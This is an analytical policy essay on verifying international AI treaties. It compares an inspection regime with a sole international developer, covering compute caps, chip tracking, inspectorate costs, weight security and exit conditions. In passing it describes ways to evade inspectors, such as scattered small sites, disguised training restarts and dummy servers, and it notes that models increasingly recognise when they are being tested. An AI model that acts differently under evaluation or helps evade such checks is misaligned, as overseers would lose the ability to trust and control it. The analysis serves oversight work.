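The difficulty of the search depends mostly on where governments set the limit. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run uses 40% of that, each chip contributes 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. Sixteen chips then reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft starts to require approval, in

10²² ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days.

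The same sixteen chips need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Less precise arithmetic roughly doubles a chip's speed, and a developer who used 50% of that doubled speed would need the two years mentioned earlier for MIRI's draft.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for controlling AI hardware. Four of them limit training, and MIRI's limit is the lowest. Al Ramiah and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, while *A Narrow Path* and an essay by Aguirre would forbid those above 10²⁷. The table adds MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI. Its last column assumes inspectors want to find a secret project before it has run for a year.

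| Limit | Proposed in | Time for 16 chips | Time for 1,000 chips | Time for 100,000 chips | Chips that reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI's draft, MAGIC | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours | 80 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 50 years | 290 days | 3 days | 800 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | *A Narrow Path*, Aguirre, Intelsat for AGI | 5,000 years | 79 years | 290 days | 80,000 |

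Nobody is likely to find 80 chips by looking for the building. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside. A site with 1,000 uses the same kind of chillers as hospitals and supermarkets. Satellites can usually identify a site with 10,000, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling plants that look odd on a small building. An 80,000-chip site would be several times larger.

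These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a secret facility with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though they think one at the upper end would be hard to conceal. The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. It comes from one open study, in which software that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than the software did.

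MAGIC and MIRI's halt both set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, so their inspectors would face the same search. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would make the search much easier, whether or not anyone had the right to exceed it. *A Narrow Path* would also require licences for clusters faster than about 100 H100s, and Aguirre for those faster than about 1,000. Their inspectors would still need to know about fairly small sites, but missing one would matter less, because 1,000 H100s would take 79 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

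The table makes inspection look more effective than it would be, for two reasons. A secret project could spread its training over several small sites. The compute needed to train a dangerous model also falls over time, so a limit that is safe today may have to be lowered.

### Finding and counting the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips instead of searching for buildings, because small sites are so hard to spot. New chips are easier to track than existing ones because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten think this makes it feasible to track every new AI chip and to halt production at any factory that governments could not monitor.

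Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. If each were as fast as an H100 and one government gathered them all, it could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month. The missing chips are probably scattered among many owners, so this total is an upper limit on what a secret project could have.

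Several of the tools for this work already exist, mostly because the United States wants to stop companies from smuggling chips to China.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors at data centres | Which chips are at a known site | In use |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Whether a secret project exists | Usable now |
| Tracking new chips from the factory | Where new chips go | Feasible, but no complete system exists |
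| Central chip registry | Who should have which chip | Proposed |
| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a running chip is | Prototype, with a commercial version in development |
| Monitoring what chips compute | Whether a site is training or running models | Mostly research |
| Tamper-proof limits built into chips | That a chip cannot break certain rules | Design stage |

Inspection is the most mature method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Inspection also depends on good records, because inspectors who do not know which chips should be at a site cannot tell which are missing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) therefore proposes a central registry of chips and their owners. For a cheap spot check, an official would pick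 a chip from the registry at random and give its owner a day or two to send it to the nearest American embassy. An international body could use its own offices instead.

People can deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment alleging that smugglers passed off dummy servers as the real ones. They recommend combining several verification methods, so that a cheat has to defeat all of them.

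One way to check a chip's location without a visit is to time its reply to a message from a server at a known location. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, since the signal may have taken a detour, and a chip that is switched off or in a warehouse does not reply. Researchers have built a rough version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. The network of servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which is little for an industry of this size.

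American politicians are considering whether to require such checks. The Chip Security Act, which would make exporters verify where their advanced chips are, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026. The industry's trade association called the requirement "potentially infeasible", but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to one of the bill's sponsors, Nvidia's staff had said in private that they could do it. Senators may add this bill and two others on chips to the annual defence act, but Congress has not yet passed any of them. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee supported stronger restrictions on chip sales to China.

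China might not trust a tool made for American export controls. Beijing has already denounced the chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A treaty would need checks that each side can verify for itself.

### Seeing what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the owners use them for. They could ask for records of every job and rerun a sample, but the owners would want to keep their code secret, and the two sides would need a computer they both trusted. Scher and Thiergart think limiting the connections between chips is more promising. Groups of, say, 128 chips could communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with other groups. That would be fast enough to answer users' questions, but training a large model across many groups would be inefficient.

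The most ambitious idea is to build the rules into the hardware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a small extra processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, that would count the chip's operations and could stop it from breaking an agreed limit. They estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add this to their designs and that older chips would stay useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Adding the processor to existing chips would be faster but less secure.

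Rival governments would also have to trust the extra processor. A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), suggests that two hostile blocs could each supply one, and that the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. This would deal with hidden back doors, as long as the blocs could agree on a protective case for the part that compares the results.

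In 2024 Scher and Thiergart concluded that most of the technical methods needed years of research, and in 2026 Scher still says checks on chip use need the most work. Under either mandate, governments that wanted a treaty sooner could rely on physical access instead, as MIRI's draft does at first. This would cost the owners more and reduce their privacy.

### Secret projects

Inspectors at known sites will not find an undeclared project. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective way to find one, and both are available today. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects with their help, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could add similar rewards to the asylum that MIRI's draft offers informants.

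Suppliers could help too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so the companies that make them may know about a site its owner has not reported.

Short-notice inspections would be the natural next step after a tip. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand them at any site in another member country, with no right of refusal, but no member has ever done so. The provision may still deter some cheats, but it is poor evidence that governments would confront a great power over a suspected data centre.

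### Checking the developer itself

A monopoly adds one site that would not exist under a halt, where a large staff builds the world's most dangerous AI systems. Governments that gave up their own frontier work would want to know that the developer trained only the models they had approved, that no member had taken a copy of a model, and that the developer's safety claims were true.

In some ways this would be the easiest site to inspect, because everyone would know where it was and the developer would have agreed to be watched. Auditors could work there full-time, as they do at American nuclear power stations. Scher lists other methods that would suit it, such as having an AI system read all the code and report only possible violations, or having employees from different departments regularly sign statements that no secret work is going on.

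The developer's size would make it hard to account for all its computing, though. With 100,000 H100s, it could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. An unapproved run of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times what MAGIC would let anyone else do, would use less than 1% of that, so inspectors would have to explain more than 99% of the chips' time to rule one out. A member government with its own people on the staff might be able to use the unexplained time for such a run.

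Copies of a model are harder to rule out. Barnett notes that during training, developers routinely spread many copies over different chips and save more. An insider could take one much more easily than an outsider could. MAGIC's isolation from the internet would help, but no one has a way to prove that an organisation has kept or deleted every copy.

The safety claims are the hardest to verify. Scher and Thiergart describe secure hardware that could prove to inspectors that they are testing the model the developer actually uses, without revealing its weights. But testing the right model does not show that it is safe. Scher notes that evaluators cannot currently establish the upper limit of what a model can do, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

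*Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* raises a different worry, that the head of such a laboratory would come to see their job as approving research. They would need unusual courage to reject every unsafe proposal for decades while scientists promised a cure for cancer. The paper gives two examples from 1986, when the operators at Chernobyl went ahead with a safety test after three earlier attempts and NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after three delays.

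Both cases are remembered because they ended in disaster, so they do not show how often officials hold firm. But they illustrate a real pressure that technical monitoring would not counter, though an inspectorate with its own power to stop the developer might. A licensing body would face similar pressure from companies, while officials enforcing a halt would have fewer proposals to refuse.

### Models that already exist

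Verification becomes much harder under either mandate if a model that people already have turns out to be dangerous to run. Barnett estimates that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few. The largest openly released models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

Models that can do AI research matter most here. A secret project today needs chips and skilled people, but Scher points out that once AI systems can do the research, it needs only the chips. Inspectors would then have to watch inference as well as training, for instance by scanning users' prompts with software or by letting chips run only models from an approved list. Both methods work only on chips that inspectors already monitor.

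A secret project would still be limited by how many chips it had. According to an earlier study by Barnett, which Scher cites, researchers used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the new methods behind two leading models. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas worked at scale.

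This is already partly a problem in late 2026. In June, Scher wrote that the leading companies were working to automate their engineers and researchers, though people remained important. AI systems now write most of those companies' code and do a growing share of their research. A treaty signed today would therefore have to cover inference in the companies' data centres from the start. Barnett's plan, from August, still allows people to run all existing models because it assumes that none is catastrophically dangerous. But Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" to include models that substantially help to develop more dangerous ones, so that assumption is becoming hard to defend for the strongest systems.

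Released models are the harder case because nobody can recall them. Scher estimates that the open-source community is perhaps several months behind the frontier. If so, soon after a company's private model can do AI research with little help, people may be able to download one that can do the same. Neither Scher nor Barnett identifies a released model that can do this yet, and Barnett warns that nobody knows how to measure exactly when a model reaches that point.

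An exclusive right to train new models would do nothing about existing ones. A sole developer would also sooner or later build the dangerous models that a halt is meant to prevent. Its auditors could monitor everything those models did while they stayed at one secure site, but if one leaked, inspectors all over the world would have to look for clusters of a few chips that might be running it.

### Whether a large lead could replace inspection

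Some people think a developer far enough ahead would not need to check on anyone. Scher and Thiergart, who otherwise favour verification, allow that this may be true in the short term. If the United States kept its lead through strong export controls and very strong protection of model weights, it could control frontier development with its own laws, without fearing that another country was doing the same work.

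To do without worldwide verification, a sole developer would need a much larger lead than any country has today. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A sole developer with that lead would lose it if it paused for a year to make its next system safe.

A joint project of the United States and China would start further ahead. Scher and colleagues think the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. This is the most favourable case for relying on a lead, but relying on it means assuming that neither country has kept a secret project of its own, and the two would have to inspect each other to be sure. They would also need good information about everyone else to know how large their lead was. And they would need to check that the export controls protecting it were working,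 since a lead in chips disappears if smugglers can sell them to rivals.

Even a large lead by the sole developer would not make less capable systems elsewhere safe. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can do so whether or not a better model exists. A lead would replace verification only if the developer could use its stronger systems to detect or stop such a threat, which would be another way of doing the inspectors' job.

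### What would settle the question

Experiments could settle some of the disagreement. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, call for exercises in which one team tries to evade a set of checks and another tries to catch it. Governments could set up test sites with 80, 800 and 8,000 chips and see which ones inspectors find with realistic access and budgets. If inspectors regularly missed the 80-chip sites, neither MAGIC nor a halt could rely on its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP without nearly complete records of who owns the chips.

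Developers could also test whether a released model, running on 16 chips or fewer, can find better training methods without expert help. If it can, inspectors cannot protect either arrangement by watching only large data centres.

Whether a monopoly would make checking easier depends on how many advanced chips everyone else could keep, which its supporters have not yet decided.

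## The authority, staff and compute each mandate needs

A verifier needs inspectors, test equipment and the legal right to interrupt other people's work, while a sole developer needs most of what a leading AI company has, along with protection from the governments that set it up. A sole developer would also cost far more. One European plan for a joint laboratory would cost €31.5 billion over three years, enough to pay for the IAEA's nuclear inspections for more than 180 years at their 2026 budget.

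### Powers over companies

Treaties bind governments rather than companies, so if international inspectors found a forbidden training run in Texas, they could not fine the company or send in the police. A verifier therefore depends on each member country to pass laws that make its orders enforceable. *Article IX* from If Anyone Builds It, part of an online version of MIRI's treaty, describes one approach, in which each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with AI researchers, tells them which work is banned and penalises anyone who does it.

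These laws would have to work quickly. The French company in the earlier example would finish its training run in about 12 days, so a pause would come too late if a court took two weeks to confirm it. A country could avoid this by making obeying a pause order a condition of the permit to train. The company would have to stop at once and could appeal afterwards. Inspectors would also need the right to enter data centres before any hearing, because the owner could use the delay to delete records.

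A verifier also needs an income that its members cannot easily cut off. Under MIRI's draft, the Council sets the budget by consensus, so either the United States or China could hold it up after an unwelcome finding. Existing inspectorates have a milder version of this problem. The chemical weapons inspectorate called on 32 member states to pay overdue contributions and acknowledged that late payments harm its operations (OPCW, 2025).

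### Ownership, immunity and control of the models

A sole developer would need the same powers over everyone else, or a separate verifier to exercise them. It would also need several powers over its own work, including ownership of the models. In Forethought's plan, a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI would build the models under contract, but the project would own them. Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

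Owning its data centres would do little for a sole developer if the host government seized them. International organisations usually sign an agreement with their host country that keeps the local police out of their buildings, and the developer would need one that also covered its chips and model weights. But the host might break the agreement to get control of AGI.

Forethought's plan includes kill switches and split weights to prevent this. Every founding country's leader would have access to the switches. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. It is unclear whether one founder could use a kill switch alone. If so, New Zealand could halt the whole project, and if not, the United States might be able to prevent the others from halting it.

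The developer would also have to decide who could use its models. Abecassis and colleagues, writing about a partnership without a monopoly, list three options: licensing the models to members, running them centrally and giving members access, or releasing them openly. A sole developer that released its weights would let anyone run and modify the model. If it kept the weights private, members would want firm rules about when it could refuse them service.

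Countries would also want rules for sharing the profits. Forethought would reserve 10% for countries in good standing, dividing half of that equally among them and half by population. If 180 countries qualified and the project made a profit of $100 billion, a country of 80 million people, about 1% of the total population, would receive $28 million as its equal share and $50 million for its population, or roughly a dollar per person. Cheap access to the models would probably matter much more to such a country than the profits.

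Somebody inside the organisation must also be able to stop it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which concerns an American government project, recommends a board of technical experts with the legal power to refuse new training runs, and a way for ordinary technical staff to trigger an emergency pause. Staff would test for dangerous abilities and report the results at regular intervals, and again each time the project's effective compute grew by a set factor. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as added computing power. In 2025 OpenAI's policy set this factor at 2, Anthropic's at 4 and Google DeepMind's at 6. A tenfold increase would trigger three reports under OpenAI's factor and one under either of the others.

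Urgent warnings would need a faster route. The paper suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for critical intelligence, which in its first year cut the time to alert the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

### How many inspectors

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, of which €171.4 million is for nuclear verification, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, as Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reported. The verification budget works out to about €57,000 per field verification, including the supporting cameras, laboratories and analysts. NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Secretariat*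 (2021), a factsheet that NTI has since updated, puts the agency's total staff at about 2,560, but many of them work on nuclear power, medicine or safety.

The OPCW is much smaller, with a 2026 budget of €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification. OPCW (2024) planned for 471 posts in 2025, only 103 of them in inspection teams. Other staff check countries' declarations, run the laboratory, translate documents and guard the building. An AI verifier would need similar support for its inspectors.

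An AI verifier would need about 5,000 inspectors to keep one on duty around the clock at each of 1,000 data centres, because each post takes about five people to fill. That is nearly fifty times as many inspectors as the OPCW has. The OPCW's job advertisement *Inspector (P-3)* lists pay of about $8,727 a month for a middle-grade inspector, which would bring salaries to about $520 million a year. Four visits a year to each site would cost less, about €230 million, if each cost as much as an average IAEA verification. Either sum is small for the countries that lead in AI.

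But governments do not always pay even small sums. The IAEA's members froze its 2026 budget at the 2025 level, although demand for its services is rising. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, warns in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* that the IAEA will probably need more money to meet its legal obligations on inspections. The OPCW cut its planned inspections of the chemical industry from 241 a year to 210 for 2026. India's delegation to the OPCW objected in *Agenda 10(e)* that the same budget could have paid for all 241. A frozen budget would hurt an AI verifier sooner, because companies build data centres much faster than nuclear plants.

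### Why inspectors have to understand training

Many of the inspectors could be technicians who check serial numbers, seals and cameras, but some would have to know how developers train frontier models. One reason is that a data centre improving a model through reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, can look much like one that is only running it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, which takes the same kind of computation as serving customers, and the developer adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. An inspector who has trained models this way would know to look for other signs, such as the operator repeatedly sending new weights to the chips that produce the answers.

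Experienced staff could also judge a developer's explanations. Large training runs often stop because a chip fails, and engineers restart them from a saved copy. A company could describe a second, secret run as a series of restarts, and an inspector would have to decide whether so many failures were plausible.

Two AI companies have recently let outside experts work inside them. One of them, Anthropic, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside banks. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

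OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

So a company can give outsiders close access and still compete. But these companies gave access voluntarily, and a verifier would need it even at companies that did not want inspectors. The verifier would also report to governments, which might need the confidential details that a company removes from a public report.

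### Who could build the models

A sole developer would need a large staff and a few people who are very hard to find. *CERN for AI*, the European plan by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, budgets for 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 a year, around five times what the OPCW inspector earns. MIRI estimated that the leading AI companies had around 5,000 technical staff.

The hardest part would be finding people who can lead a frontier training run. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, estimated in a 2025 interview quoted in If Anyone Builds It that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with the huge amount of computing this takes. That is not many more than the OPCW's inspection teams employ. Abecassis and colleagues say that Meta struggled to reach the frontier, despite plenty of chips and data, partly because it had too few leading researchers.

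They are still optimistic about recruitment, because 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But this figure includes people who left those countries long ago and may not want to return, and a widely cited researcher may not be able to manage a large training run. A legal monopoly would probably attract more of these researchers than an appeal to their origins, because it would be the only place they could lawfully do frontier work.

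A verifier needs fewer of these experts, but it would pay them less than a company and would not let them build anything. Recruiting them would be easiest under a complete halt, because companies would no longer have frontier jobs to offer.

### Computing for tests and for training

A verifier needs enough chips to test models, develop its tools and rerun samples of the work that developers declare. The number depends on the size of the runs it has to check. At the speed used earlier, 1,000 H100s could rerun 1% of a 10²⁴ FLOP training run, the largest that MIRI's draft allows, in about 7 hours. The chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices.

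If companies could train models with 10²⁷ FLOP, rerunning 1% of one training run would keep the same cluster busy for 290 days. The verifier would have to buy more chips, check a smaller sample or use the developer's chips under supervision. A sample of 0.01% would take about three days. A verifier that licenses frontier models therefore needs much more compute than one that enforces a low limit, though far less than a developer.

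Juijn and colleagues estimated in 2024 what a European laboratory would need to match the leading companies by 2026. They settled on about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, each of which contains two AI chips, at no more than five sites. Over three years, the laboratory would spend:

- €13 billion on chips
- €6.5 billion on buildings, cooling and other infrastructure
- €5 billion on the connections between chips
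- €4.5 billion on staff
- €1.5 billion on electricity
- €1 billion on other operations.

The electricity figure looks too high. The stated assumptions are 470 megawatts of equipment running 80% of the time at €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, with a quarter more power for cooling and other overheads, which gives about €0.9 billion. The difference hardly affects the total, and the Centre for Future Generations kept its estimate at €30–35 billion in its 2025 follow-up. Under its plan, the money would come from the EU, member countries and private partners, and some would be earned by licensing technology and renting out computing capacity.

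The plan's budget of about €10.5 billion a year may not be enough to keep up. Abecassis and colleagues expected American companies to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. Based on past trends, they also projected that the most expensive training run would cost $480 million in 2025, $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. The most expensive cluster would cost $3 billion, $5.7 billion and $20.6 billion in those same years.

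On these figures the European laboratory could afford a leading cluster for a few years. But the projections leave out salaries, and a developer conducts many experiments and several large runs. Other forecasts are much higher. Amodei expected runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026, roughly four to nine times the projection for that year.

Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The cost would have to grow about 4.6-fold a year to reach that level by 2030 from $480 million in 2025. It would reach only about $38 billion at the 2.4-fold annual growth that Abecassis and colleagues assume. Forethought does not show how it arrived at its figure, which matches AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast for the cost of a whole cluster. A developer can use a cluster for many runs, so $1 trillion may be too high for a single one.

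The uncertainty matters because Forethought wants its project to pay for runs three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. One such run in 2030 could cost anywhere from about $115 billion to $10 trillion. Forethought admits that even $1 trillion might be politically difficult, so it wants the project to start soon, while a large lead is cheaper. Governments could help by ordering chips years in advance, commissioning power plants and waiving environmental rules. Forethought accepts that this would speed up AI development, but thinks it worthwhile if the developer gains the ability to slow down or stop later.

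However, a sole developer needs such a large lead only if others are still racing. If the ban on other developers held, the sole developer could work at whatever scale it considered safe. MAGIC, for example, would start with systems about as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI trained on a cluster equivalent to only 2,000 to 5,000 of the newer chips, according to Juijn and colleagues. Better enforcement could save a sole developer a lot of money, and a government that doubted the enforcement would want to pay for a much larger cluster.

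### What a thief could take

Someone who broke into a verifier's files could learn where the world's AI chips are, which sites inspectors plan to visit and how companies train their models. The treaty text from If Anyone Builds It would also require researchers to report any banned method they discovered by accident, and the reports would go to the international body. Its files could come to hold the most dangerous ideas in AI research. A thief would still need the chips and skills to use those ideas, and inspectors would have some chance of noticing.

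A thief who copied a sole developer's model weights could skip the training and run the model on a few unmonitored chips.

The OPCW's 2025 plan assigned 44 of its 471 posts to confidentiality and security. The organization is still improving security at its headquarters after demonstrators forced their way inside in 2021. An AI verifier would need stronger protection, but it could limit the damage from a breach by leaving code and weights at the companies and reading them there, as MIRI's draft largely requires. A sole developer would have to hold the weights itself to run its models.

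Forethought's plan to split the weights would protect stored copies better than models in use, because chips need the weights in a usable form to run a model. The developer would also need governments' help to keep out foreign intelligence agencies. But the governments most able to help would have strong reasons to take a copy themselves, and would have citizens on the developer's staff.

### The hardest demand for each

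The power to stop a training run in the United States or China would be the hardest thing for a verifier to get. The verifier could hire enough inspectors and buy enough chips for less than many governments spend on a single large weapons programme. But both countries would have to let foreigners interrupt their leading companies, and keep complying when doing so hurt them. MIRI's draft does not fully secure this power, since either country could veto an order to stop.

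A sole developer would need at least tens of billions of euros, and staff who now work for the developers it would replace. Governments could provide both if they were frightened enough. Stopping any government from taking the models for itself would be harder, because the developer would depend on its host countries for land, electricity and protection from spies.

| Need | Verifier | Sole developer |
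|---|---|---|
| Authority over others | Entry to sites, power to pause runs, national laws to enforce its orders | The same, directly or through a separate verifier, plus a ban on rivals |
| Authority over its own work | Control of its staff, tests and records | Ownership of models and data centres, immunity from its hosts, control of deployment, rules for sharing benefits |
| Staff | Hundreds to thousands of inspectors, some with experience of frontier training | About 3,000 in the European plan, including some of the few people who can lead a frontier run |
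| Compute | About 1,000 chips under a low limit, more if it licenses frontier models | 200,000 GB200 units in the European plan, fewer if the ban on rivals holds |
| Yearly cost | Probably hundreds of millions of euros | About €10.5 billion in the European plan, possibly far more in a race |
| What a thief gains | Trade secrets, chip locations, banned research | Working frontier models |
| Hardest demand | Power to stop American and Chinese training runs | Keeping the models out of the hands of its own members |

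## How a monitoring-only regime could end the acute risk period

The most common objection to a verifier is that it can only postpone the danger. While a ban holds, nobody builds superintelligence, but it keeps getting cheaper to build. If the ban then fails after 20 years, the world faces the same danger with less warning. MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) accept part of this objection. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and prefer a halt, but they list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks.

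A verifier that reliably stopped everyone from exceeding the limits would end the acute risk period, but only for as long as it stayed reliable. Its supporters need either a ban that can last indefinitely or some change during the ban that makes it unnecessary.

Earlier treaties offer little guidance on when to end a monitoring regime. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover countries that want to leave early.

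### Waiting for safety research

MIRI's draft relies mainly on safety research. Governments would lift the limits once researchers had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues leave the details open but suggest four conditions:

- alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of solving the problems they set out to solve;
- experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence;
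- strong controls exist on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models;
- a globally monitored project is developing AI with due caution.

They add that leaders might want to deal with mass unemployment and concentrated power first. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they want a treaty that could last for decades. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the online companion to the MIRI researchers' book, suggests that eighty years might well be enough.

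For this to work, researchers must be able to learn what they need from systems that are safe to study. MIRI's own view makes that doubtful, because Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems, where people might not recover from a failure. Extra decades with today's models would help only if the lessons carried over to those systems. A mathematical guarantee might avoid this difficulty. Finke describes a proposal to extract the algorithm a model has learned and prove that it obeys a safety rule. People could in principle do this before using the model, but many AI developers treat it as intractable.

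Other researchers hope that AI systems will do most of the alignment work, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble. An early AGI might be too weak to solve alignment, and a stronger one might be too dangerous to trust with it.

The fourth condition would change the type of regime. Finke assumes that governments would let the global project build and keep everyone else under the original limits. The project would then be the sole developer, and the verifier's inspectors would protect its monopoly. On this route, MIRI and the supporters of MAGIC disagree more about what has to happen before such a project starts than about whether it should ever exist.

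The condition might also never be met. Finke points out that governments might not want to create the project, because it would need a level of cooperation that is perhaps unprecedented and could become powerful relative to any one member. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the ban in force by staying out.

### Building under licence

Governments could instead raise the limit in steps and let companies or states build models under supervision. A company that wanted to train a model with 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP might have to wait while others trained models with 10²⁵ FLOP and inspectors studied the results.

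Inspectors would have to be able to tell whether the next step was safe. Scher and colleagues say that nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training it. Tests on finished models have limits too. Finke describes a 2025 study by Zou and colleagues in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a system produce harmful output in ten test cases. No tester succeeded in all ten, but several people did within five days of the researchers opening the challenge to the public.

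Each step in licensing would bring more organisations closer to superintelligence, so licensing would end the acute risk period only if the systems stayed controllable at every level of capability, or if people used them to build defences that made the remaining danger manageable. If neither happened, the licensing body would have to stop raising the limit at some level and enforce a ban on anything more capable.

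### A permanent ban, more capable people or better defences

Some people want certain kinds of AI never to exist, and governments can ban them through a treaty with no end date or exit clause, like the UN Charter. Under international treaty law, a member usually cannot leave such a treaty unless all the others consent. A narrow exception allows a member to leave after a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks the most likely such change would be an outside country gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

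A permanent ban would end the acute risk period only if enforcement survived every change of government and technology. The book's companion notes that people have avoided a large nuclear war for eighty years. But nuclear inspectors had an easier job in one respect, because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb did not fall by two-thirds every year, as the computing power needed to train an equally capable AI has.

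MIRI's researchers do not want a permanent ban. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* says that people should eventually build AI smarter than themselves, and recommends investing in ways to enhance adults' intelligence. MIRI presumably hopes that enhanced people could solve alignment problems that today's researchers cannot. Someone would first have to find a safe technique that enhanced adults enough to do this, before the ban failed. The page describes no such technique and gives no timetable, and it says people can support a halt without accepting this idea. Enhanced researchers might also find more efficient ways to train AI, so the research ban would have to apply to them too.

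The last possibility is that defences improve until the world could survive a violation. Vaccines, secure software and better disease surveillance would reduce the harm from a leaked or illegal model. Scher and colleagues support this work but doubt it is enough. Some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, are much cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defenders eventually gain the advantage, as they may in computer security, attackers could have capable AI before defenders had fixed every important system. Better defences might make it safe to relax the rules on moderately capable models, but they would protect much less well against a superintelligence working against people, because it could invent attacks nobody had prepared for.

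### How long a compute cap can hold

All these routes take time, and better training methods steadily weaken a compute cap. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI's draft assumes, the computing needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, in five years. To hold ability constant, the Technical Body would have to lower its 10²⁴ FLOP cap to

10²⁴ ÷ 243 ≈ 4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

That is below the draft's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP. If the thresholds stayed the same, anyone could by then train a model as capable as the largest one the treaty initially allowed, and would not have to report it.

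The search for chips would get harder too. Scher and colleagues note that the minimum cluster size inspectors must monitor also shrinks threefold a year, so a threshold of 16 H100s would fall to a single chip in about two and a half years. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

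The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study's central estimate was that the computing needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval corresponds to a fall of between 1.8-fold and 6.3-fold a year.

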